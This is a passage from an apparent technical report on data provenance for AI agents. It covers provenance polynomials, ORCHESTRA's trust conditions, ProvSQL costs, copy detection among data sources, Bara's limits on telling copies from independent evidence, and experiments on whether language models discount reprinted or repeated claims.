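| How many derivations does it have? | 1, 1, 1 | plus | times | 2 | 1 |
| What clearance does it require? | secret, confidential, public | the lower level | the higher level | secret | confidential |

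A result is trusted if at least one of its derivations uses only trusted rows. A reader has clearance to see the result if they can access every row in at least one of its derivations.

In the table, an agent with confidential clearance can see the balance of 900 but not the balance of 120, because test data are often less restricted than real accounts. Access control alone would leave this agent with only the false record. An untracked copy can also expose a secret balance. If the warehouse row has its own token b and somebody has marked the warehouse as public, the clearance required for the 120 falls from secret to confidential, so the agent can read the balance from the copy.

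The number of derivations is a poor measure of the strength of the evidence. It is 2 for both the tracked copy (2ac) and the untracked one (ac + bc). To count distinct sets of source rows (witnesses) instead, one can discard the polynomial's coefficients and exponents, which gives its why-provenance. The tracked version has one witness, {a, c}, and the untracked version has two. Two is still too many, and a probability calculation that treats the tokens as independent would wrongly count b as new evidence.

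The number of derivations also depends on how the query is written. Cheney and colleagues give two queries that return the same rows, but one unnecessarily joins a table to itself. One output row has the polynomial t under the simpler query and t² + tt′ under the other, where t′ is another row of the table. An agent could double the apparent support for a result by writing a query with a redundant join. Both queries have the same minimal witnesses (those that contain no smaller witness), so these are a safer basis for comparing results.

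### ORCHESTRA and the trust conditions of its participants

Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania used these polynomials in ORCHESTRA, a data-sharing system for biologists. Biological databases often contradict each other, and biologists did not agree on which one was authoritative, so each database's administrators had to decide for themselves.

*Update Exchange with Mappings and Provenance* (Green, Karvounarakis and colleagues, 2007) describes a system in which each participant keeps its own database and imports rows from the others through mappings, which are rules that translate rows from one database's format to another's. The provenance of an imported row records both the source rows and the mappings. Each participant sets trust conditions, which can refer to a source, a mapping or the content of a row. For example, a participant might accept everything from one database but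 reject certain values from another.

Their worked example concerns three databases of organism names, called GUS, BioSQL and uBio. BioSQL is about to import a row that has two derivations. One comes from a GUS row, p₃, through the mapping m₁. The other combines BioSQL's own row p₁ with a uBio row p₂ through the mapping m₄. The provenance is therefore

m₁(p₃) + m₄(p₁p₂)

BioSQL trusts both mappings and the rows p₁ and p₃, but not p₂. The derivation through m₄ fails because it needs p₂, but the derivation through m₁ holds, so ORCHESTRA accepts the row. If BioSQL also distrusted m₁, ORCHESTRA would reject the row. If ORCHESTRA had only a list of the three contributing rows, it would have to either reject everything that involved p₂ or accept everything that involved p₃, and either rule would sometimes give the wrong result.

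Trust conditions accumulate along a chain of imports because each participant receives only the rows that the previous one accepted. In the same example, BioSQL rejects a different row from GUS, so uBio never receives a row that would have been derived from it. Leaving part of the filtering to neighbours saves each participant work, but if a neighbour rejects good data by mistake, everyone further along that route loses it too.

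Databases that import from each other can create circular support. *Provenance in ORCHESTRA* (Green, Karvounarakis and colleagues, 2010) shows a BioSQL row for the housefly with two derivations, one from GUS and one in which the row helps to produce itself. In a larger loop, several rows could still derive from each other after the original entry was gone. So when somebody deletes a row, ORCHESTRA checks whether the rows that depended on it still trace back to something a participant entered, and deletes those that don't.

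The participants do not need to agree on their conditions. The system can evaluate the same stored provenance under contradictory policies without repeating the exchange. It can also compute trust scores and, when two rows conflict, keep the one with the higher score. At the refund company, the finance team could accept only balances derived from the ledger, while the developers who maintain the refund screen could also accept the test row.

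The 2007 experiments measured ORCHESTRA's speed and size on artificial configurations built from a protein database. The system handled insertions among up to 10 participants with full text, and up to 20 when the researchers replaced the text with integers. Tannen put the overhead of its provenance at about 30%. These figures show that a system can apply such conditions at the scale of a small scientific community, but the experiments did not measure how well biologists chose their conditions or how many errors the conditions kept out.

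### What a coarse graph loses

Queries are only part of what happens to a company's data. People also edit spreadsheets, and scripts move files between systems. The W3C's PROV model, introduced in Section 1, can describe all of these because it does not depend on a query language. It represents provenance as a graph with three kinds of node. Entities are things with an origin, such as a file, table or row. Activities are processes that use some entities and generate others. Agents, which PROV defines broadly, are whoever or whatever is responsible for the activities. In the refund company, the nightly job is an activity that uses the ledger table and generates the warehouse table, and the data team is the agent responsible for it.

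In PROV, whoever writes the description decides how much data counts as one entity. Each row could be an entity, but then somebody has to supply the links between rows, which a database can derive automatically from a query. A log of jobs is much easier to keep, and its entities will usually be whole tables or files.

Suppose the nightly job reads both the ledger and the test data. The coarse graph then links the warehouse table to both, so the warehouse rows with 120 and 900 have the same ancestors. An agent that rejects anything with test data in its history will discard the correct balance, and an agent that accepts anything with the ledger in its history may pay out 900. The row-level annotations, a and s, would have distinguished the two rows.

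A coarse graph also doesn't distinguish inputs that a process needed together from inputs that were alternatives. Tannen remarks that recording joint use alone is "basically like keeping a log", and considers recording alternatives essential for trust as well. ORCHESTRA's provenance graph can make this distinction because its nodes are single rows and single uses of a mapping. Several arrows into a mapping mean that it needed all of those rows, while several arrows into a row mean that any one of the derivations would be enough.

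Some steps can only be described coarsely. Cui and Widom (2003), in *Lineage tracing for general data warehouse transformations*, extended their method from queries to arbitrary processing steps. Their procedures use what is known about a step's structure, but also work when nothing is known. In that case, the cautious assumption is that any output may depend on any input. The same applies to a language model, because nobody can trace its internal data flow in this way.

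### Exclusions and totals

The original semiring method covers queries that only combine and pool rows. In such queries, removing an input can never add a result, but it can when a query excludes rows. Suppose the refund company keeps a list of known test entries, row f on this list names C-17's balance of 900, and the agent's query leaves out everything on the list. Annotating the result requires a form of subtraction called monus. The annotation of the 900 becomes (s ⊖ f)c, which in a trust calculation means "s and not f, and c". If somebody distrusts the list and sets f to "no", the 900 comes back, provided nobody has distrusted s directly. An agent that applied the rule "when in doubt, distrust the source" to every table would lose its protection against the test row.

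In 2017, Tannen listed several competing ways to handle subtraction, which follow different algebraic laws. Tannen also noted that it was still unclear how to track negative information, such as why a row is missing from a result. This matters for agents because they may report an empty result as a true absence, as happened with the hazard search in Section 2. An empty result has no rows, so it has no polynomials to inspect.

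Totals need a different extension. Amsterdamer, Deutch and Tannen (2011), in *Provenance for Aggregate Queries*, keep the tokens inside the computed value. If a query adds up every balance it finds for C-17, including the tracked warehouse copy, the total is 1,140, and its annotated form is

a∗120 + a∗120 + s∗900

Setting s to 0 removes the test data and leaves 240, which is still wrong because the query counted the ledger balance twice. The annotated form shows the duplication, since a appears twice, but the agent or its software has to look for it. Lineage would list the rows behind the total but not how much each one added.

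### What current systems support and cost

*ProvSQL* (Sen, Maniu and Senellart, 2025) describes a free extension of the same name that adds provenance to PostgreSQL, a widely used database. The extension gives every row in a tracked table a random identifier and rewrites each query so that every result also gets an identifier, computed from the operation and the identifiers of its inputs. A separate file stores how the identifiers are connected, with one entry for each row and each operation. A user can later supply values for the original rows and have ProvSQL compute trust, counts or other properties of the results.

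ProvSQL supports joins, unions, exclusions, duplicate removal, and totals in the final step of a query. It also accepts totals computed from other totals, but Sen and colleagues write that the provenance of such totals has no clear definition for semirings in general. If a query is unsupported, ProvSQL returns an error instead of inadequate provenance. Only six of the 22 standard queries in TPC-H, a common benchmark for business databases, ran unchanged. The missing features include queries nested inside conditions, and outer joins, which keep rows that have no match. Agents that write SQL for business analysis are likely to use both.

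Estimates of how much ProvSQL slows queries vary widely. Sen and colleagues found that queries took around two to three times as long with provenance as without it, and that this ratio hardly changed between 1 and 10 gigabytes of data. However, on a machine with 64 gigabytes of memory, a query with eight totals over the largest table ran out of memory once the database exceeded 2 gigabytes. *A DBMS-independent approach for capturing provenance polynomials through query rewriting* (2025), which presents a rival system called DataProv, reports an average overhead for ProvSQL of 6,126% at 1 gigabyte, or about 62 times the original running time, and 24,848% at 100 megabytes. The choice of queries or the version of ProvSQL may explain the gap, but hardware is unlikely to. Each set of figures also favours the system built by the team that reported it. A company that wanted to use ProvSQL would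 have to time its own queries.

A less detailed form of provenance can cover more queries. *You Say 'What', I Hear 'Where' and 'Why'* (2018) derives where- and why-provenance for all 22 TPC-H queries. It replaces each query with a pair of queries, so the database in effect does the work twice. The paper calls this overhead a "provenance tax".

Sen and colleagues found that most earlier provenance systems had become obsolete or hard to install. Perm, for example, is an unmaintained modification of an old version of PostgreSQL. ORCHESTRA no longer compiles because some of the software it needs was on servers that have disappeared.

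### The values behind the tokens

These calculations all start from values that somebody assigns to the input rows. In ORCHESTRA, each participant states which original entries it trusts, and in ProvSQL the user supplies the values. The algebra carries these values through to the results without checking them. If the test row carries the false origin "ledger", a rule that trusts all ledger rows sets s to "yes". The annotation sc then evaluates to "yes", and the agent receives the balance of 900 as a trusted result.

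Tracking does make such an error easier to repair. Once somebody discovers where the row came from, they can change the value of s in one place. Every result and tracked copy that depends on the test row is then corrected the next time the database evaluates its polynomial. The change does not reverse refunds the agent has already paid.

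## Why copies cannot be told from independent records by content alone

Annotations don't help an agent if the nightly job copied the ledger row into the warehouse without tracking the copy. The agent can still compare the two rows and try to judge from their contents whether it has two pieces of evidence or one. Bara (2026) proved in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* that no method of comparison can always get this right.

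### Two matching rows

Suppose an agent needs to check whether C-17's balance is 120, and considers "yes" and "no" equally likely before it looks. It finds two rows that confirm that balance, each from a source that the agent knows is right 70% of the time.

Suppose the true answer is "yes" for 100 such questions and "no" for another 100. If the second row is a copy of the first, both rows confirm the balance in 70 of the "yes" cases and wrongly confirm it in 30 of the "no" cases. The balance is correct in 70 of these 100 cases, so the agent's confidence should be 0.70, the same as with one row. If the two sources make their errors independently, both rows confirm the balance in 49 of the "yes" cases (0.7 × 0.7 × 100) but in only 9 of the "no" cases (0.3 × 0.3 × 100). The balance is then correct in 49 of 58 cases, so the agent's confidence should be about 0.845. For any reliability p above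 one half, the agent's confidence should be p if the second row is a copy and p²/(p² + (1 − p)²) if the errors are independent.

The agent sees the same two rows in both situations, so a fixed rule that looks only at the rows must give the same answer in both. The best compromise is about 0.772, halfway between the two correct answers, and it is wrong by about 0.072 in either case. Bara shows that choosing the answer at random doesn't reduce this error.

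An agent that knew what share of such pairs were copies could at least give an answer that was right on average. If half were copies, that answer would be about 0.753, which is too high for every copied pair and too low for every independent one. The agent also cannot get this share from the two rows, because it depends on the company's systems.

### The limit set by the root source

Counting all records from one root source as a single piece of evidence would be safe but too strict. If ten agents read the same long contract, each may notice a clause that the others missed, though none of them can learn anything from the contract that isn't in it.

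Bara states this limit using mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let Θ be the fact in question, E the root source, and Y any collection of reports made only from E. Then

I(Θ; Y) ≤ I(Θ; E)

This follows from a standard result, the data-processing inequality. Someone could produce the reports from E alone, by summarising, translating or rewording it, so the reports can't contain more information about Θ than E does. Bara calls a report an "epistemic Sybil" if it adds no information about Θ to the reports already received. The name comes from Sybil attacks, in which one participant in a network poses as many.

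To work out how much several readings of one source are worth, Bara uses a model with two kinds of error. The source differs from the truth by a random error with variance σ², which every reading inherits. Each reading then adds its own error with variance ν². Averaging many readings removes the reading errors but leaves the source's error untouched. The share of the total variance that comes from the source is ρ = σ²/(σ² + ν²), which is also the correlation between the errors of any two readings. In this model, m readings are worth as much as

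m / (1 + ρ(m − 1))

independent readings. If ρ is 0, this equals m. If ρ is 1, it equals 1, however many readings there are. In between, it rises towards a ceiling of 1/ρ. For example, Bara's experiment gave an estimate of 0.33 for ρ, so 32 readings of one document would be worth 32/(1 + 0.33 × 31), or about 2.8 independent ones, and no number of readings could be worth more than about 3.

Survey statisticians have long used this formula for samples in which people from the same household or district resemble each other. In *Split the Labor*, Wu (2026) proposes using it to discount sources that share an origin when a system combines a language model's readings of many sources, but the deployed system that Wu measured still uses a weighted vote. Bara shows that the discount is exact if all errors are normally distributed and every pair of reports is equally correlated. Otherwise, it is an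 approximation.

### Thirty-two readings of one memo

Bara tested these predictions with more than 20,000 calls to a small language model. The model read short memos about the quarterly revenue of fictional companies. A memo gave one segment's revenue directly, a second as a percentage of the first, and a third as growth over the previous quarter. The model had to work out the total, which the memo never stated. The figures in each memo also differed from the company's true revenue by a random amount, so the model could read a memo perfectly and still get the true total wrong.

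In the main test, the model read a single memo up to 32 times for each of 300 companies. A naive method combined the readings as if they were independent and calculated a 95% interval, a range that should contain the true revenue 95% of the time. The range contained it 94.0% of the time with one reading but only 26.3% of the time with 32, because the method narrowed the range as though each reading came from a separate memo. At 32 readings, the typical error was about five and a half times the reported uncertainty.

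A provenance-aware method, which treated all the readings as coming from one memo, kept coverage between 85.0% and 94.0%. It still fell short of 95% because it assumed that the model made independent errors on each reading, when the model tended to repeat its errors. Averaging 32 readings reduced the standard deviation of the error only from about 96 to about 87, whereas independent reading errors would have reduced it to about 52. Using 100 other companies, Bara estimated the correlation between reading errors at 0.72. This raises ρ from 0.33 to about 0.81, so the 32 readings held only as much information as about 1.2 independent ones. A method that accounted for this had coverage between 94.0% and 95.3%. Bara presents the correction as exploratory because the simpler method's failure prompted the test, although none of the correction's parameters came from the test data.

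A second test kept the number of readings at 16 and varied the number of memos. With one memo, coverage was 40.0% for the naive method and 86.0% for the provenance-aware method. With 16 memos, each read once, coverage was 92.7% for both. The naive method's low coverage therefore came from the reports' common origin, not their number.

Bara also tested a deduplication method that used only the reports. It compared the written explanations that came with the estimates, grouped similar ones and counted each group as one report. For each of 200 companies, Bara supplied four reports that came either from one memo or from four. Separately, Bara replaced the explanations with stock text in either similar or different wording, leaving the estimates unchanged. A perfect method would have found three more groups with four memos than with one. This method found 0.04 more, which is indistinguishable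 from no effect. Using different rather than similar wording, which should have made no difference, added 1.43 groups.

No similarity threshold reliably identified which records came from the same memo. At every setting, the method either merged at least 84.6% of similarly worded pairs from different memos or separated at least 84.6% of differently worded pairs from the same memo.

This test was deliberately artificial. The stock explanations did not draw on the individual reports, so they could hardly have shown which memo a report came from. The result shows that wording can make such a method completely wrong, but not how often this happens in practice. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) gives some idea from a test on real news articles, in which a text-similarity detector linked 92% of lightly edited reprints to their originals but none of 200 articles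 that a language model had reworded. The memo experiments also used only one model and one kind of task. Bara gave the provenance-aware method a complete and correct record of which memo each reading came from, and few companies have such a record for all their data.

### Inferring copying from shared errors

Database researchers faced this problem well before language models, because websites copy from each other without saying so. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) inferred copying by comparing sources across many items. Its main idea is that shared errors are much stronger evidence of copying than shared truths. Two students who both name Paris as the capital of France probably didn't copy, but a teacher will suspect them if both write "Lyons" and then make the same unusual mistakes on the next two questions.

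The calculation needs three numbers: how often a source is wrong when working independently, how many wrong values are possible for each item, and how much of its data a copier copies. For a set of bookstore listings, Dong and colleagues used an error rate of 0.2, 100 possible wrong values and a copying rate of 0.8. Two independent sources are both right with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Both are wrong with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, but they give the same wrong value in only one in a hundred of those cases, so the probability of a shared error is 0.0004. If one source copies from the other, a shared error is far more likely, because the copier reproduces the other source's mistakes.

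| What two sources give for one item | Probability if independent | Probability if one copies | Effect on the odds of copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same correct value | 0.64 | 0.77 | × 1.2 |
| The same wrong value | 0.0004 | 0.16 | × 400 |
| Different values | 0.36 | 0.07 | × 0.2 |

Suppose the refund company's warehouse and a support team's spreadsheet both list balances for the same five customers, and the chance that one was copied from the other is 20% before anyone compares them. The two lists agree on four balances and differ on the fifth. If the four shared balances are all correct, the probability of copying falls to about 9%. If one of the four is wrong, for example because both lists give C-17 a balance of 120 instead of 210, the probability rises to about 97%.

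How strongly a shared answer suggests copying also depends on how accurate the sources are. *Scaling up Copy Detection* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2015) gives an example with lists of US state capitals. If two lists that are right only 20% of the time both give "Atlantic" as the capital of New Jersey, this shared error multiplies the odds that a particular one copied the other by about 49. Even a shared correct answer multiplies these odds by about 5, because two such poor sources would rarely both be right by chance. If both lists are right 99% of the time, a shared correct answer has almost no effect on the odds.

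This method requires knowing which values are wrong, but people usually compare sources to find that out. Dong and colleagues therefore estimate which sources copy, discount the copiers' votes, choose the most likely true values, and repeat the process, using these values to re-estimate the copying. In their example, five sources list the employers of five database researchers. Only the first source is entirely correct, and the fourth and fifth copy from the third, with some changes. A simple majority vote gets three of the five employers wrong.

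At first, the algorithm also assigns a probability of 0.87 to copying between the first two sources, because they share three values. After the first round of discounted voting, it treats those three values as correct, and the probability drops to 0.18. For the third, fourth and fifth sources, which share errors, the probability stays at 0.97 or above. The algorithm then identifies four of the five employers correctly, and all five once it also gives more weight to accurate sources.

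The discount is gradual because a copier may add some data of its own. If three sources give the same value, each pair has a 0.4 probability of copying, and a copier copies 80% of its data, their votes count as 1, 0.68 and 0.46, or about 2.1 in total instead of 3. Like the formula for the effective number of reports, this gives related sources more combined weight than one source but less than the same number of independent ones.

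Dong and colleagues checked the author lists chosen from the bookstore data against the covers of 100 books. Simple voting chose the correct list for 71% of the books. Accounting for copying raised this to 83%, and also accounting for source accuracy and the similarity of author lists raised it to 89%.

Copy detection had mixed results on other data. In *Truth Finding on the Deep Web*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2015) collected flight information from 38 websites and stock data from 55. Over a month, a method with copy detection chose the right value for 98.7% of the flight items, compared with 88.7% for simple voting. On the stock data it did worse than voting, at 88.4% compared with 92.2%. Many sites gave numbers that differed very slightly from the true value. The copy detector treated these as errors, so it classified sites that shared them as copiers.

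Recorded provenance helped where inference had failed. On one day's stock data, the method scored 89.2% when it had to infer the copying. Its score rose to 95.8%, the best of any method tested on that data, when Li and colleagues gave it the copying relationships they had found by inspecting the sites, along with measured accuracy figures for each source. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the copying information from that of the accuracy figures.

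### How copy detection gets around the theorem

These successes don't contradict Bara's theorem, because copy detection uses more information than a single pair of matching reports. It compares sources on many items and assumes that independent sources rarely make the same mistake. Dong and colleagues' basic model assumes that each item has one true value and many equally likely false ones. It also assumes that a source's errors on different items are unrelated, and that independent sources are more likely to give the true value than any particular false one. Later versions of the model relax some of these assumptions, and in simulations the results held up well when the data violated others.

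Even for yes-or-no questions, a long enough comparison can reveal copying. Two independent sources that are each right 70% of the time agree on 58% of questions and on ten in a row only about 0.4% of the time, whereas exact copies always agree. But two independent sources that are each right 99% of the time agree on ten in a row about 82% of the time, so their agreement is weak evidence of copying. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) likewise notes that looking for shared mistakes doesn't work when the copied source is a good one.

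This limits the method inside a company, where the ledger is usually accurate and the nightly job copies it faithfully. Undetected copying usually does little harm, because the copied values are right. Removing known copiers improved simple voting only from 90.8% to 92.3% on the stock data, where 11 of the sites drew on one fairly accurate supplier, but from 86.4% to 92.7% on the flight data, where the copied sources were often poor. Copying does harm when the ledger contains a rare error, such as the mistyped balance. An agent that has seen the two databases agree on thousands of correct balances has no evidence of copying, so it may treat the warehouse as independent confirmation of the mistake.

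Records written by language models also weaken the assumption that independent sources rarely share an error. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 models to about 12,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, against 13% if they had chosen at random. With the error and copying rates used for the bookstores, one shared error would multiply the odds of copying by about 32 if wrong answers were random, but by only about 10 at the observed rate of coincidence. Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models had more similar errors, so better models may make this problem worse.

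### What a complete lineage graph leaves open

A lineage graph can supply information about origin that the records' contents lack. If the graph shows that the warehouse row is an exact copy of the ledger row and has no other source, an agent knows that the warehouse row adds no evidence. Independence is harder to establish, because a graph contains only the links that somebody recorded. Two records with separate root sources in the graph may still not be independent. Bara's examples are two datasets that sample the same population, two sensors affected by the same environmental noise, and two documents that rely on a common source neither of them mentions. Someone may also have deliberately left a link out.

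Kim and colleagues found that when a Google model and a model from the company Writer both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time. The researchers knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two models. The matching answers strongly suggest a common origin, but a lineage graph built from public information would show two separate roots.

Models can share errors even without such a close connection. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven developers to judge whether one sentence followed from, contradicted or was neutral towards another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391, so the formula for the effective number of reports gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such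 item. Kohli estimates that only a small part of the panel's poor performance arose because some items are hard for every model.

Knowing that two models come from different developers doesn't show that their errors are independent. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) studied 15 models using probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity to predict whether it treats a claim as true. With one type of probe, the correlation between errors was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. But both models in a pair accepted a false claim almost as often when they came from different families (8.9% of the time) as when they came from the same one (9.8%). With another type of probe, this happened slightly more often in the different-family pairs.

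Contradictions can expose some shared errors without anyone knowing the right answers. If two models both label as true that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72, both have made a mistake. Gorbett and colleagues use such pairs of opposite claims to calculate a minimum rate of shared error. However, if both models label the false claim true and the true claim false, their answers are as consistent as correct ones would be. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) similarly concludes that, without outside evidence or further assumptions, neither the scores AI judges give nor the disagreement between those scores can reveal an error that all the judges share.

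A model's training is another source of information that lineage graphs usually omit. Suppose an agent summarises an annual report that misprints a well-known company's revenue, and the model corrects the figure from memory. The graph lists the annual report as the only source, but the figure came from the model's training data. The summary may therefore contain evidence that the report lacks, so the root source shown in the graph no longer limits how much evidence the summary can contain. The model's memory could also be wrong, and a second agent built on the same model might make the same false correction to a different document. The two summaries would then agree despite having separate root sources in the graph.

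Bara used fictional companies so that the model's training would not affect the experiment, and checked that the model could not usefully guess their revenue from their names. For real companies, a graph can list the model as an input to every record it wrote. This shows that the records share an input, but not how strongly their errors are correlated. Bara could estimate that correlation only because the true revenues and the contents of the memos were known. To do the same, a company would need a set of its own records with verified answers.

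## Experiments on whether language models use provenance information

Even if the refund company has correctly recorded that the warehouse row for C-17 is a copy and that the balance of 900 came from a test script, and the agent's search returns both facts with the rows, the model may still answer as if it had not received those facts. Several research teams have tested this by giving models the same claims with different origins and measuring how the answers change. Most of the tests use invented people, companies or events so that the models cannot answer from memory.

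### Named sources and repeated claims

*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested 13 open-weight models with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each model read two tables about the same invented person, product or place. The tables differed in one value, such as the person's nationality, and both values were equally plausible. The model then had to pick one. The researchers measured the probability of each answer, first without any sources and then with a named source for each table. The invented sources were government agencies, newspapers, social media users and private individuals.

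All 13 models favoured a value with a named source over one without. When both values had sources, 11 of the 13 favoured government agencies and newspapers over both kinds of individual. Newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers also had more influence. Nothing in the test made a government agency more accurate than a social media user, so the models must have learned this ranking in training. At the refund company, a label that reads "ledger" might influence a model for the same reason, whether or not the label is true.

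Repeating a claim was enough to reverse the ranking. Schuster and colleagues set a government agency against social media users, the most and least favoured sources, and repeated the social media users' value in three ways:

- Two identical tables from two different users moved the answers by 33.9 percentage points on average, and every model now favoured the users' value.
- Two identical tables from the same user moved them by 30.0 points, which also reversed the ranking, although the repetition added no new source.
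- A single table with both users' names in its heading moved them by only 6.2 points, and the models still favoured the government agency.

The models therefore responded mainly to repeated text and much less to the number of sources. If a search returns the same stale balance from two old snapshots, an agent could likewise favor that balance over the one in the ledger.

Telling the models to assess the sources and disregard simple repetition reduced the effect, but in most cases it did not restore the original ranking. Schuster and colleagues therefore trained one small model, Gemma-3-4B, to give the same answer with and without repetition. A frozen copy answered each question from two tables. The trained copy was given the same question with one table repeated and learned to match the frozen copy's answer. The sources were newspapers and private individuals in training, and government agencies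 and social media users in the test.

The training, combined with an instruction to consider the sources, cut the effect of repeating an unsourced claim from 45.9 to 9.6 points when a government agency contradicted the claim. Together they also weakened the model's preference for the government agency over no source, from 29.6 to 21.5 points. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) describes a related method that trains a model to update its estimate on new evidence but not when someone merely relays a report.

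Repetition seems to matter less when nothing contradicts the claim. In *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, Ross, van der Vegt and Koopman (2026) asked open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters about invented events and gave them up to five documents, all supporting the right answer. Extra copies or paraphrases of one document did not significantly improve the answers. Documents of different genres, such as a news story and a blog post about the same event, improved correctness by 17% to 47%. These models only had to extract an uncontested fact, whereas Schuster and colleagues' models had to choose between two values with little other evidence.

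### Reprints as confirmation

Repeated text is common in the news. Metales and colleagues searched 200,000 English articles from 2017 to 2019 for near-copies, using a detector that compares overlapping five-word sequences. It linked 18.9% of the articles to a near-copy from another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because the sample contained only about 28% of the full collection and left out the matching articles for many copies.

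The team classified 150 of the linked pairs. In 52, both outlets had used the same news-agency story. Another 40 came from titles with the same owner, and 22 were syndicated articles. Nine were press releases or republished articles, and the other 27 were false matches caused by shared boilerplate such as login pages. Removing boilerplate before the search eliminated most of the false matches in the sample and left the overall figure at 18.9%.

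Metales and colleagues then tested whether such copies persuade models. Four models each judged 80 false claims about invented people after reading one or more reports from invented outlets. Some prompts included a note that all the reports were reprints of one wire story, and others included a table listing the same original source for every report. The figures below are the shares of false claims each model accepted as true.

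| Model | One report | Three reprints | Three reprints with note | Three reprints with provenance table | Three reports in different words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 0.06 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| phi4 (14B) | 0.21 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.49 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 1.00 |

The models accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates as false ones, because they had no way to tell which were true. The figures therefore measure how persuasive the reports were, not how well the models detected lies. A model that treated three reprints as one source would accept as many claims after reading all three as after reading one report. Llama 3.2 and phi4 accepted far more, and the note did not significantly change that. The table helped with Llama 3.2 but not with phi4.

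Gemini 2.5 Pro reacted too strongly to both the note and the table. Three reports that share a source are no less credible than a single report, yet the model's acceptance fell from 0.64 for one report to almost zero for three. With the note, it also rejected the true claims. When the researchers allowed "unsure" as an answer, it answered "unsure" for every claim with the note, which is more defensible.

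The same model was also vulnerable to wrong labels. When the researchers described three differently worded reports as rewrites of one story, its acceptance fell from 1.00 to 0.36. The opposite error, calling identical copies independent, did not significantly raise acceptance in any model. Wrongly labeling reports as having a common origin could therefore make an agent discard good evidence.

Adding copies sometimes lowered acceptance, which fell to 0.44 for Llama 3.2 and 0.50 for phi4 when the models saw ten reprints instead of three. Prompt length did not explain the drop for phi4, whose acceptance was still 0.93 when the researchers mixed three reprints with seven unrelated reports.

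### Removing copies before the model reads them

If a model does not respond to a note about copies, software can remove the copies before the model sees them. Metales and colleagues simulated a news stream in which each false claim had one original report and ten copies. Software grouped the copies it detected and showed the model only the earliest report from each group. This cut the share of false claims that phi4 accepted from 0.57 to 0.33, although neither the note nor the table had much effect on that model. The share fell from 0.56 to 0.35 for Llama 3.2, from 0.63 to 0.47 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.75 to 0.65 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Flash improved least because it usually accepted a claim after a single report. Acceptance of true claims fell by at most 4.2 percentage points on average.

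The detector catches 92% of lightly edited copies, but with ten copies it has about a 57% chance (1 − 0.92¹⁰) of missing at least one, which then looks to the model like a second source.

This detector fails completely on articles reworded by phi4, Llama 3.2 or Gemini 2.5 Flash. Metales and colleagues therefore added a second test, which treats the later article as a copy if fewer than 40% of its names, dates, numbers and quotations are new. It caught 91% of phi4's rewrites and wrongly flagged one of 100 pairs of independent reports.

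The team then ran both detectors on about 15,000 real news articles into which they had inserted the claims. With reworded copies, the rate at which phi4 accepted lies fell from 0.67 to 0.14, and Llama 3.2's rate fell from 0.62 to 0.09. When the rewriting model also invented details to make the copies look like separate reports, the final rates were higher, at 0.34 for phi4 and 0.25 for Llama 3.2. Acceptance of true claims fell by 2.4 percentage points for phi4. It fell by 10 points for Llama 3.2, because repetition had also raised that model's acceptance of true claims.

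The second test worked much less well on human journalism. It recognised only 17% of pairs in which two journalists had worked from the same source, because journalists usually add their own material. Neither detector helped against two outlets that coordinated a lie without copying each other.

### Recognising an origin without using it

Most of the models in these experiments are small or older. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, tested 13 models, including several from 2026, on 500 invented scenarios. In one test, two sources disagreed about a fact. One had been right in seven of its last eight reports and the other in four. The researchers asked each model which source had the better record and, in a separate request, which answer it would choose. They then swapped the records and repeated both requests.

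A model that always followed the better record would change its choice every time, an effect of 100 percentage points. In another test, the researchers varied whether two reports came from one original observation or from two. The table shows results for six of the models.

| Model | Identified the better source | Effect of swapping the records (points) | Effect of independent observations (points) |
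|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | 0.7 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 | 26.9 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 | 18.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 55.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 0.4 |

All six models could identify the more reliable source, but Qwen3.8-27B never changed its answer accordingly. Swapping the records had an effect of 0.7 points for Qwen3.5-27B, 4.0 for Qwen3.6-27B and zero for Qwen3.8-27B, so newer versions did not necessarily do better.

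The results also depend on the scenario. GPT-6 Sol hardly responded to independence in the test shown in the table, but in a simpler comparison, replacing two messages about one observation with two messages about separate observations changed its choices by 42.3 points. A single score for how well a model uses provenance would hide such differences. A larger effect is not always better, because most of these conflicts had no established right answer.

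Zhang, Jiang and Lu tried explicit instructions on three Qwen models and found that they made a large difference in two. Repeating the facts about each source just before the question raised the effect of swapping the records from 1.0 to 25.6 points in Qwen3.5-27B and from 4.6 to 13.6 points in Qwen3.6-27B. Adding a rule for weighing the evidence raised it to about 65 points in both. In the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, the effect stayed below one point throughout, although the rule made the model respond more to whether reports shared an origin.

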